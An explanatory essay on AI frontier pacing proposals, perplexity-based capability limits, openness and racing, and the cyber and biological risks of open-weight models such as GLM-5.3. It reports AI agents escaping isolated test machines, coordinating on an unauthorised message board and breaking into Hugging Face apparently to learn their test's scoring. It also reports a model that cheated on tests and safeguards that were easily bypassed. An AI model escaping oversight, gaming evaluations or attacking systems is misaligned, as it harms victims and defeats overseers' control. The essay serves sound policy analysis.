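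In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) thinks the chance of losing control of AI depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing internally, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the comparison to rolling dice, in which the chance of disaster is fixed. If he is right, the danger is a reason to build more slowly, and a permanent ban would be unnecessary.

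### From a prohibition to a speed limit

The strictest well-known proposal came in October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* gives two conditions for lifting the ban: scientists must broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the public must strongly support building it. More than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. One signatory explained in Asia Times that they wanted a global ban, unlike the temporary pause that an open letter requested in 2023.

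This proposal shifts the burden of proof by forbidding development until those who favour it have persuaded most scientists. Because it requires consensus rather than certainty, it falls a little short of the super-strong form of the precautionary principle, but it does not specify how broad the consensus must be or who would declare it. The proposal also requires public support, which technical evidence alone cannot satisfy. This requirement resembles the Wingspread demand that the people affected take part. The public currently seems closer to the signatories' position than to the companies'. A comment under *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025), a forum post about the call, cites polling in which 64 per cent wanted superhuman AI held back at least until certain things about it had been proved, while 5 per cent supported fast, unregulated development.

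"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter signed by employees of AI companies on 28 July 2026, asked for much less. Its 1,324 signatories, by Willison's count, included Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes these as tools for slowing down if that ever becomes necessary. The letter did not say that it already was, and did not try to shift the burden of proof. It asked for option value, or in its own words "the option to buy time" for security measures and oversight (reprinted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

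They addressed the government because competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone. Suppose two laboratories both prefer a slow, careful race to a fast one. Each gains by overtaking a rival that slows down and has to keep up with one that speeds up, so both speed up and end up in the fast race neither wanted. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Two months later, Amodei (2026) went further than the letter in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that developers must slow how fast they improve their models so that work on the risks has time to catch up. He still expected progress to seem fast. In November he proposed principles for legislation, which Mowshowitz (2026) lists in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. They include risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators who work inside a company with an employee's access, and a speed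 limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A duty to assess risks makes a company produce evidence, but it shifts the burden of proof only if the company must stop when the evidence is inadequate.

OpenAI has come closer to that. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and developers reward its successes. This puts the burden earlier than Amodei's tests before release, since a company would have to justify making the model at all. But OpenAI described full safety cases as an aspiration, and did not yet think it could make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power stations.

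The agreement AI companies signed the next day was looser. At the White House, their leaders accepted voluntary standards that include independent audits and protection against AI systems gaining unauthorized access, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Audits may reveal a danger, but the terms do not require a company to prove safety before it trains its next model.

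Altman and Brockman proposed two principles of their own on 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Downes (2026) quotes both in a commentary of the same title. There should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and progress past each threshold "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place". The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. This requirement puts the burden of proof on developers, as the October 2025 statement does, but it applies at every threshold and a company can meet it without public consent.

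Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories obeyed it, or what would happen to one that did not. It only ties the first threshold to whether people can still monitor what models do. Downes calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is fair if developers decide for themselves when to loosen the limits, but the same two principles would restrict development if the threshold were fixed and the judge independent.

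### Perplexity as a measure of capability

A speed limit needs a speedometer. Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Before each token, the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that did come next, and the text has N tokens, then

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N), and perplexity = e^loss.

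A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 1 in 8 has a loss of ln 8, about 2.08, and a perplexity of 8. This is the same uncertainty as choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Better models have lower loss and perplexity, so a limit on capability would be a perplexity that developers agree not to go below.

Pachocki had proposed the measure a week earlier and published OpenAI's own scores, although this showed competitors where the company stood. Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has remained useful while models have outgrown many other tests. Loss also has an advantage over thresholds based on computing power, such as the 10²⁵ operations in the EU's AI Act, because loss falls when a company gets more out of the same computation, while the number of operations stays the same. An employee of the evaluation group METR made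 this point in a comment that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's scores and explaining how a limit on them could mislead. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) considers loss an excellent research tool. But developers measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and before the reinforcement learning that teaches it to write code or solve science problems. A limit on loss would therefore miss much of what makes a model capable. It would also be easy to game and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which Lorica notes has its own alignment problems.

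OpenAI's figures support him. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but Lorica gives their capability scores as 127 and 149, and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz finds little change in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025. The same limit would restrict more today, because OpenAI's pretraining has improved sharply since GPT-5.3.

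In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much a cap could slow progress. Among open-weight models that reason before answering, those with the same perplexity improved 52 per cent as fast as the best models did overall (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent). If the best models normally gained 10 points a year on a capability index, they would still gain about 5 under a cap. Ivanov concludes that a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, because laboratories unable to improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else. He does not know whether the result holds for closed models.

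Comparing models from different companies is harder than comparing one company's models, because developers divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 200. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens, its loss per token is 2 and its perplexity is about 7.4. If the other divides it into 130, its loss per token is about 1.54 and its perplexity is about 4.7, so it looks much better even though it predicts the passage no better. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens solves this problem, but differences in training data still affect the scores.

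The scale also can't be used to predict which abilities will appear at which point. Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would fall where on OpenAI's graph. A regulator could see that a planned model would have lower perplexity than any before it, but not whether it would be able to escape from a laboratory. Kaplan acknowledges that Pachocki wanted limits based on loss "and other measurements", so the objections are strongest against a cap on loss alone. Loss is more useful as a signal that a model needs close testing than as evidence that a model below the limit is safe.

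### Bostrom on openness and racing

All of these limits would apply to both closed and open laboratories. In 2017 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at the University of Oxford, asked in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* whether openness itself makes a dangerous race more likely. He considered different kinds of openness, such as sharing source code, scientific results, data, safety methods, capabilities and goals. He expected most sharing to do good in the short term, because more people can use what already exists. He worried about the period just before someone builds AI far more capable than people.

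When a leading laboratory publishes its research, its rivals don't have to repeat the work. The field speeds up, but the followers gain more than the leader, so its lead shrinks. A smaller lead matters because some safety measures take time or make a system less capable. For example, a laboratory that is 12 months ahead can do six months of necessary safety work and still finish first. If publishing has cut its lead to four months, a rival that skips the safety work may overtake it, so the laboratory has to choose between safety and finishing first.

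Bostrom did not conclude that secrecy was better overall. He distinguished the problem of controlling an AI system from the political problem of getting its owners to use it for the common good. Openness makes control harder by making the race between developers closer, but it can help with the political problem by spreading the benefits and making a small group less likely to monopolise them. He thought that sharing safety methods and being open about goals would probably help with both problems. He also noted that faster progress is worth more to people alive now, who may otherwise die before the benefits arrive, than to later generations.

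Some of the argument's premises are weaker than they were. Sharing research still helps followers catch up, but much of the acceleration that worries Amodei comes from AI systems working inside closed laboratories, and secrecy doesn't slow a company that uses its own model to build the next one. Secrecy also protects a leader's margin less than Bostrom's argument requires. The best open-weight models are only months behind, and competitors can use distillation to copy some of what a closed model can do without seeing its weights or its research.

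Another premise is that a leader will use its margin for safety. A company could equally use it to win customers or attract investors. Some evidence supports Bostrom, since OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", as Constantin quotes it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published a month before, had already connected the company's pace to the Hugging Face break-in and to early signs that its model Astra might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. So a company with a narrow lead did pause, but it did so after a serious accident, and nobody knows whether it would have paused without one.

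Openness about capabilities remains the most awkward case, because it can make a race more dangerous but is also needed to end one. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams that can gain speed by skipping precautions. The danger rises with the number of teams, the hostility between them, and how much they know about one another's capabilities. A team that learns its rival is just behind has a reason to cut corners. By that reasoning, OpenAI and Anthropic may have intensified the race by publishing their loss curves. But they cannot agree on a limit without comparing their models.

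Publishing weights differs from publishing research but has some of the same effects. It narrows the leader's margin, because rivals can start from a finished model instead of training one from scratch. But it spreads control less than Bostrom's argument suggests, because the chips needed to run the largest models and train their successors remain concentrated. A laboratory can adopt the most useful part of his analysis without accepting the rest, by publishing its safety methods and withholding research that would speed up its competitors.

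### What a delay costs

Delaying AI would also delay any cures it makes possible, and some patients would die in the meantime. Amodei wants to slow development even though he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He writes that his father died of an illness that became curable only a few years later.

Bostrom returned to the subject in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which considers mainly the interests of people now alive. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will die without it. In his simplest calculation, people have about 40 years left on average, while medicine that kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old would give them about 1,400. On these figures, building superintelligence raises life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone, p, is below about 97 per cent, because (1 − p) × 1,400 is then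 greater than 40.

He also considers how long to wait, because the choice is rarely between building it now and never building it. About 0.75 per cent of the world's population dies each year. As a simpler example, suppose that superintelligence would end death from illness and age, but has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone if companies build it today. Building it now saves 80 per cent of people on average. If a year of safety work would reduce the risk to 19 per cent, waiting saves 0.9925 × 0.81, or 80.4 per cent, and is worthwhile. If the year would reduce the risk only to 19.5 per cent, waiting saves 79.9 per cent, which is fewer people than building it now. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by at least 0.6 percentage points a year.

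How long to wait therefore depends on how quickly safety research reduces the danger, not on its size alone, and a pause without that research only leads to more deaths. Bostrom finds that under many assumptions the best course is to reach the capability quickly, then pause briefly before full deployment so that researchers can study the actual system. He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. His plan requires a developer to keep control of a finished system during the pause, and people who want limits on development doubt that a developer could.

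The result changes once future generations count. Bostrom himself argued in 2003, in *Astronomical Waste*, that on a utilitarian view reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years, because so many people could live later. Jonas would reach a similar conclusion without this calculation. People who count only the living also have reason to doubt the figure of 97 per cent, which depends on the assumptions that superintelligence would quickly deliver nearly endless health and that people would otherwise keep dying at today's rates. Less powerful AI might find many of the same cures. The October 2025 statement would leave researchers free to use it, so banning only superintelligence would lead to fewer deaths than halting all AI development.

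Limits can also give the lead to developers who refuse them. If careful laboratories stop for a year and a careless one is six months behind, the careless one will finish the year six months ahead. Amodei fears that not building the technology "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". This is a strong objection to a long halt by one company or country. It is weaker against a short pause by a laboratory with a comfortable lead, and it doesn't apply to a limit that every serious competitor observes. Such a limit would depend on countries being able to check on one another.

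Progress may also continue out of public view. Lorica reports Anthropic's warning that a company barred from training a larger model can still look for better training methods. It could then apply them all at once when the limit rises, and the public would face a sudden jump instead of several small steps it could learn from. A company might also stop announcing new models and use them only for its own research, where recursive self-improvement would begin. Amodei's proposal to give evaluators an employee's access is meant to address this problem, because they could see experiments that never become products.

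### Agreements among competitors

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), a critic of technology companies, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A limit that holds every developer at its current level protects the leader, so someone other than the leader should set it.

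Competition law reflects the same suspicion. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to hold back better products could deprive customers of quality and choice. Good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition would lead engineers to design unsafe buildings, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. AI companies defending an agreement to slow development would have to make a very similar argument about the dangers of a race.

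Antitrust law is strict partly because competitors can agree to hold back technology that would protect the public. In 1969 American carmakers settled a case in which the Justice Department accused them of conspiring to slow the development of anti-pollution equipment. AI companies that agreed to slow down might instead be protecting the public from a dangerous technology, but a judge would have to decide whether they were, while experts disagree about how dangerous the models are.

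Companies can reduce the legal risk by acting separately. As Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea, each laboratory could individually commit not to cross a limit until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. A company may slow its own work, but if rivals discuss the limit with it first and then all do the same, a court may infer an agreement. Encouragement from officials does not exempt them. Legislation avoids this problem because companies can obey a law without agreeing with one another. It also involves people the companies did not choose. "Pacing the Frontier" was therefore right to turn to the government.

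Open weights make any agreed limit harder to keep, whether companies or legislators set it. If a developer publishes a model just within the limit, anyone with enough computing power could train it past the limit without demonstrating any safeguards. A cap on perplexity would be especially easy to evade, because someone who downloads the model could add reinforcement learning without changing its pretraining score. If regulators discover that the limit was too high after a company has published a model, lowering it will not remove the copies people have already downloaded.

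A limit designed for closed models would have to be lower for open ones, to leave a margin for the capabilities others could add after release. The margin needed will change as training methods improve, so one that is adequate this year may be too small in three years. Developers of open models would object that such a rule keeps them permanently behind developers of closed ones.

Although open models are harder to hold to a limit, outsiders can more easily measure them against it. Anyone can measure the perplexity of a published base model on text of their own choosing, as Ivanov did. With a closed model, outsiders have to trust the developer's figures or send someone in to check them.

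## What open release has done for attackers and for defenders

Anyone can download an open-weight model and test it, so outsiders know a good deal about what the best ones can do. Much of the recent evidence comes from two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. Testers found that GLM-5.3 could attack software almost as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had thought too dangerous to offer to the public. The effects of releasing such a model are harder to determine.

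### What a release adds

A model that writes fraudulent emails does little extra harm if criminals already have other tools that write them just as well. A developer deciding whether to publish a model therefore needs to know the marginal risk, which is the risk that the release would add. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues made this the standard question in 2024, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They asked researchers to specify the threat, establish how much of the harm already happens and how well existing defences work, and only then show what open models add. They also asked researchers to consider how easily people could defend themselves against the added risk, and to state their assumptions.

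Kapoor and colleagues found that most earlier studies of misuse had skipped some of these steps. Some biology studies, for instance, showed that a language model could supply dangerous information but didn't check whether the same information was also on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws, but considerable risk in the creation of fake sexual images. Their judgement about software was reasonable for the models of 2024, but models have changed since then.

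The same release can also help defenders, so its overall effect is the harm it prevents minus the harm it adds. Suppose criminals make 1,000 serious attempts to break into hospital computer systems each year and 10 per cent succeed, so there are 100 break-ins. After a capable model is released, they make 1,500 attempts, but hospitals use the model to repair their software and only 7 per cent succeed. There are now 105 break-ins, so the release has done slightly more harm than good. If the repairs had cut the success rate to 6 per cent, there would have been 90 break-ins, fewer than before the release. Neither a rise in attacks nor a large number of repairs is enough to show whether a release was wise.

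Nobody has good estimates of these quantities for real releases. The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, which more than 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that open-weight models benefit researchers and organisations with little money, but that their safeguards are easier to remove and their misuse is harder to trace. It left open whether AI would help attackers or defenders more in computer security. The report predates Mythos Preview and both GLM models.

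### GLM-5.2 and the break-in at Hugging Face

Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded and tested the model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates it as probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, with hacking skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. GLM-5.2 refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose. But it refused none of the ten tasks that required building a working attack on part of the Chrome browser, since nothing in their wording was plainly malicious.

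A month later, in July, this model helped defend Hugging Face against an attack by AI agents, programs in which a model carries out long tasks by itself. The agents had escaped from supposedly isolated computers on which OpenAI was testing them. The *Brief independent investigation* published by the evaluation group METR in August 2026 found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored.

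Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gives the victim's account of the attack. The agents uploaded a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the software that processes datasets. Over a weekend, they collected passwords and other credentials and moved through several of the company's internal systems. They accessed a limited set of internal datasets, but Hugging Face found no evidence that they had altered its public models.

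Hugging Face's own AI tools had detected the intrusion. To find out what the intruders had done, its staff needed to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading closed models, but the work required submitting large numbers of real attack commands, and the suppliers' filters blocked these because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines. It helped them reconstruct the attack in hours instead of days, and the stolen credentials in the log stayed on the company's systems.

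This is good evidence in favor of open weights. Hugging Face urgently needed a capable model, and no supplier could block the one it had downloaded. The attack also came from agents whose weights were private.

Hugging Face's experience is weaker evidence for publishing the most capable models. GLM-5.2 was well behind the best closed models at hacking but good enough to analyse a log. A rule that held back only models like Mythos Preview would have left GLM-5.2 available. Hugging Face wrote that the experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and advised other companies to have a model ready on their own machines before an attack. Small organisations may struggle to follow that advice, since CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on servers with expensive data-centre chips.

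Supporters of withholding can point instead to the attackers, agents that broke into a well-defended technology company although nobody had told them to. If people could download an equally capable system, some would deliberately use it to attack others. That is a reasonable fear, but the incident doesn't show how often this would happen or how many such attacks defenders with similar models would stop.

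### GLM-5.3, from announcement to release

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company had trained it to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. The model scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test built from flaws that people had already found, and beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights for two weeks because it thought the model was so capable. During the delay, only selected security partners could use it, and the company admitted that it could not control what people did with the weights after their release.

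A researcher at Concordia AI said that, as far as they knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes the remark as a sign that Chinese developers are managing these risks better. Concordia wrote its framework for releasing open models with Z.ai, so it is not a neutral observer. Z.ai also added filters for risky requests, monitoring of the model's work and training to refuse malicious tasks, but users who download the weights can avoid all three.

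Z.ai then released the 320-billion-weight model under a licence that lets people do almost anything with it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai also offered OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for flaws. An article reposted by traeai suggests that the model could help companies find weaknesses in their systems more cheaply. But two weeks is a short head start compared with the 90 days that the industry normally allows for repairs.

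On 17 September, CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3, which it called the most capable open-weight model yet at hacking and placed about four months behind the best American models. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), which Anthropic published on 29 September, concluded that the model significantly increases what attackers can do, while also helping defenders.

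Their main evidence came from ExploitBench, which gives a model known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code on web pages. An exploit is a program that uses such a flaw to make software do something its makers never intended. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports from Anthropic's results that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2 per cent) and Mythos Preview in 56 (13.7 per cent). A difference that small could easily be chance. In a harder internal test, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program in 4 per cent of attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 per cent. GLM-5.2 never managed it, so Z.ai had made a large advance in about two months.

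Z.ai reports its own ExploitBench results as percentages, which do not match Anthropic's counts, probably because the benchmark gives partial credit. According to CAISI, a model can earn 16 flags for each of 41 flaws, the early ones for steps such as crashing the browser and the later ones for gaining control of it. A model that earned eight flags for every flaw would score 50 per cent without completing an attack. In CAISI's own run, Mythos Preview earned 57.2 per cent of the flags, about four times its rate of complete exploits in Anthropic's test. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4 per cent, and CAISI later gave the open model Kimi K3 a score of 32 per cent.

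Partial credit is useful for tracking progress, because a model that can only crash a browser today may be able to take control of one next year. The number of complete exploits is a better guide to what an attacker can do now. Both measures overstate the help criminals get from the American closed models, because CAISI tested those models with their outer filters switched off.

Anthropic also tested GLM-5.3's safeguards, which Fasano and colleagues got past in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts, depending on the technique. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The simulation measured whether the model would cooperate, not whether the attack would have worked. Within days of the release, other developers had published versions of GLM-5.3 that rarely refuse.

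Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results, but they are credible because CAISI reached a similar view of the model and anyone with the weights can repeat most of the tests. Two other groups have since run their own tests.

### Tests on real software and simulated networks

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, examined the "patch gap", the time between a software maker publishing a repair and users receiving it. Firefox is open source, so its maker, Mozilla, puts repairs into the public code before releasing a new version. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) explains that Mozilla describes these repairs as ordinary improvements to avoid drawing attention to the flaws. A skilled attacker can still compare the old code with the new and work out what was wrong.

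In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) found that GLM-5.3 could do this by itself. They gave it a version of Firefox, some simple tools and the public changes to the code. For each of six versions, it built a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer as soon as the page loaded. Each attack needed about $1,000 of computing power. These versions were current between 17 September and 26 October, so ordinary users were exposed until 27 October, when Mozilla fixed the vulnerability after a warning from Epoch.

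The same approach failed against Chrome, although Epoch spent about $100,000 on the attempt. *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026), a Russian news report on the test, adds that a better model might succeed. It also reports Epoch's advice that software makers shorten the gap between publishing a repair and delivering it to users, and avoid publishing several repairs at once if an attacker could combine the flaws. Firefox's openness lets volunteers check its code, and it also gave the model its clues. Mozilla could deliver repairs as soon as it publishes them, but would then have less time to make sure they work.

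The security company Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could carry out a whole attack. It gave the model 13 scenarios based on real incidents and run in simulated networks. Each step in a scenario depended on the one before. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model completed three scenarios at least once and refused none. Irregular had not recorded a better result for an open model.

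In a separate test, the company hid flaws in well-known open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code memorised during training played a part in about 80 per cent of the successes that Irregular examined. The model could compare the altered program with the original, which it could not do with private software such as a hospital's booking system. Scores from tests on famous programs may therefore exaggerate what a model can find elsewhere. This objection applies less to the Firefox test, because Mozilla made those repairs after Z.ai had trained the model.

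noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) gives another reason for caution about test scores. In the research paper that introduced CyberGym, AI agents caused 759 crashes, but people who checked them by hand confirmed only nine previously unknown flaws. An attacker has to do that checking too, or get a model to do it.

### What a quiet month can show

On 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that there was "little public evidence that much has changed". No one had publicly traced a serious attack to the model. Lambert also suggested that if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more break-ins but no disaster. He thought that the prediction made by people who warned about open models could now be tested and would probably turn out to be wrong.

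The lack of reported disasters does count against the most alarming forecasts. In April, the podcast host Rob Wiblin said that Mythos Preview would cause "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states. A disaster that shut down hospitals or power stations across a country would have made the news, whichever model the attackers used.

A lack of reported attacks is much weaker evidence about ordinary crime, because investigators can seldom tell which model a criminal used. Suppose someone thinks GLM-5.3 is equally likely to be harmless or dangerous, where a dangerous model has an 80 per cent chance of causing a serious attack in its first month. The month passes and no attack is traced to the model. If investigators could trace nine in ten such attacks, this person should now put the chance that the model is dangerous at about 22 per cent. If they could trace only one in ten,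 the figure should be about 48 per cent, close to the original 50.

The true share is probably nearer the lower figure for downloaded models. When someone misuses a closed model, its developer can find the conversations in its records, and several developers publish reports about such cases. No company has records of what people do with weights on their own machines. Blanco reports that Lambert also said in October that public information links most known attacks to closed models, which this gap in records may partly explain. Attackers may prefer closed models because they are better and easy to use, but the published cases would look much the same if they didn't.

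The comparison with April has another weakness, because attackers with GLM-5.3 in September faced better-defended software than attackers with Mythos Preview would have faced in April. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview almost five months before the weights of GLM-5.3 came out, and in that time Project Glasswing's partners repaired some of the worst flaws. The quiet month therefore doesn't show whether open release was always safe or the delay worked.

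Two weeks after Lambert's article, on 21 and 22 October, researchers and companies disclosed so many serious flaws and break-ins that people began to speak of "Black October". Le Fil IA's *[AINews] Octobre noir* (2026) lists a flaw that let strangers run programs on websites written in PHP, and another that had been in the programming platform GitLab since 2014. Microsoft reported that a group aligned with China had used an open program called ARTEX to attack more than 2,250 organisations' accounts. In some cases the group gained high-level access in under three hours.

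These cases don't settle the argument about open weights. ARTEX directs a model through the steps of an attack, and such a program can use an open or a closed model. The GitLab flaw became news because someone had found it and GitLab had fixed it, and defenders hope AI will help them find and fix flaws too. A surge in disclosures could mean that attackers are winning or that defenders have begun to fix long-neglected flaws.

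At the end of the month, Lambert (2026) returned to the subject in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He largely stood by his argument but said he was nervous about it. He conceded that "fine" might undersell the expensive change coming in how companies make and maintain software. He also mentioned a huge theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which had just become public. The Record reported in November that the FBI blamed North Korea, and Binance's investigation described sham job interviews and the hijacking of one of the company's own AI tools. The case does not show that open weights helped the thieves.

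### Attack and defence in computer security

Lambert's best reason for calm is that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. An attacker using the Firefox exploit needs a website to carry it and victims who visit the site, and a thief then has to turn stolen files into money. Joshua Saxe, who led AI security work at Meta, starts from the same fact but is more worried. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, he argues that no single task holds most criminals back, so a model that is superb at one task changes little for them, but a private agent that is fairly good at many tasks could change their work completely.

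Irregular's results give Saxe some support, because GLM-5.3 connected several stages of an attack without help. But it failed in ten of the 13 scenarios, and real companies have staff who notice intruders. Saxe does not think attackers have won yet. The introduction to his interview in ChinaTalk's *cyber apocalypse now* says AI has mostly favoured defenders so far, partly because they have used it to remove large numbers of flaws. It also says he expects governments to train open models such as GLM and Kimi further and turn them into weapons.

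Defenders benefit from the wide reach of each repair, and they can also examine their own private code, which attackers usually can't see. Their large disadvantage is that they have to find nearly every flaw. Suppose a program contains 100 flaws that a model can find, and its makers use the model to find and repair 90 of them. An attacker uses the same model for a shorter time and finds 10 of the 100 at random. The chance that at least one of those 10 is still open is about 67 per cent. If the makers had repaired 99, it would be 10 per cent.

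Giving defenders the model first therefore helps a lot if they can find and repair nearly all the flaws, and much less if they repair only most of them. Project Glasswing left a backlog of repairs, which showed that repairing flaws now takes longer than finding them. In one of Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 turned a publicly known flaw into an exploit for $20.40, so organisations that put off updates can no longer count on attackers lacking the skill or the money. Delaying a model's publication by a few months would help these organisations only if they used the time to install repairs.

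Open models can help with that work. A small software company can scan its code every night with GLM-5.3 without paying for each request or waiting for Anthropic's approval. Nobody has yet counted how many companies do this, so it is unclear whether enough do. The available evidence is consistent with a modest gain for either side in computer security, but not with the view that open models only help defenders or with the immediate collapse that some people predicted in April.

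### Why biology may be different

Mozilla repaired Firefox within weeks and could send the new version to its users over the internet. Nobody can protect people from a new virus that quickly, and an attacker would have to succeed only once. Scientists published the genome of the covid-19 virus in January 2020, and British regulators approved the first vaccine to complete large trials that December. That was exceptionally fast for a vaccine, but the virus had already killed more than a million people, and making and distributing enough doses took much longer.

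A biological attack is much harder to carry out than a cyberattack. Someone who downloads GLM-5.3 needs only a target to run a cyberattack, but a biological attack also requires a laboratory, materials and practical skill. Any one user is therefore far less likely to cause a catastrophe in biology, though the possible harm is far greater. Evidence that a release did little damage in computer security is almost no use for estimating either the likelihood or the harm of a biological catastrophe.

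In *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), Götting and colleagues found that expert virologists averaged 22 per cent on difficult practical questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored about 44 per cent. AI models also seem to help beginners make written plans. Anthropic reported in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 that people planning how to obtain a biological weapon scored 63 per cent with the model and 25 per cent with only the internet. Anthropic could not rule out that the model would help real attackers, so it released the model with stricter safeguards.

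*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by Zhang and colleagues (2026), found a similar effect on computer-based problems, where beginners with language models were about four times as accurate as those without. But answering questions on a computer is very different from making a virus, and the results of the best laboratory trial so far were much less alarming. In that trial, reported by Hong and colleagues in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), 153 beginners spent weeks on laboratory tasks like those involved in making a virus. Only 5.2 per cent of those with AI models completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those with only the internet.

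That difference is small enough that it could be due to chance, but the trial does not rule out a real benefit. People with AI did slightly better on four of the five tasks. When the researchers combined the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62 (more than double the chance of success). The result offers some reassurance about the models tested, which date from the middle of 2025, but open models have since overtaken them, so it is weak evidence about a model published today.

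The trial compared people who had AI with people who did not. To answer Kapoor and colleagues' question about a new open model, researchers need to compare what it provides with what existing open models already provide instead. OpenAI did this before publishing gpt-oss-120b, but there is less public evidence for the Chinese models. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models, but considerably more often and in more detail than American ones. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the result does not show that they would work in practice.

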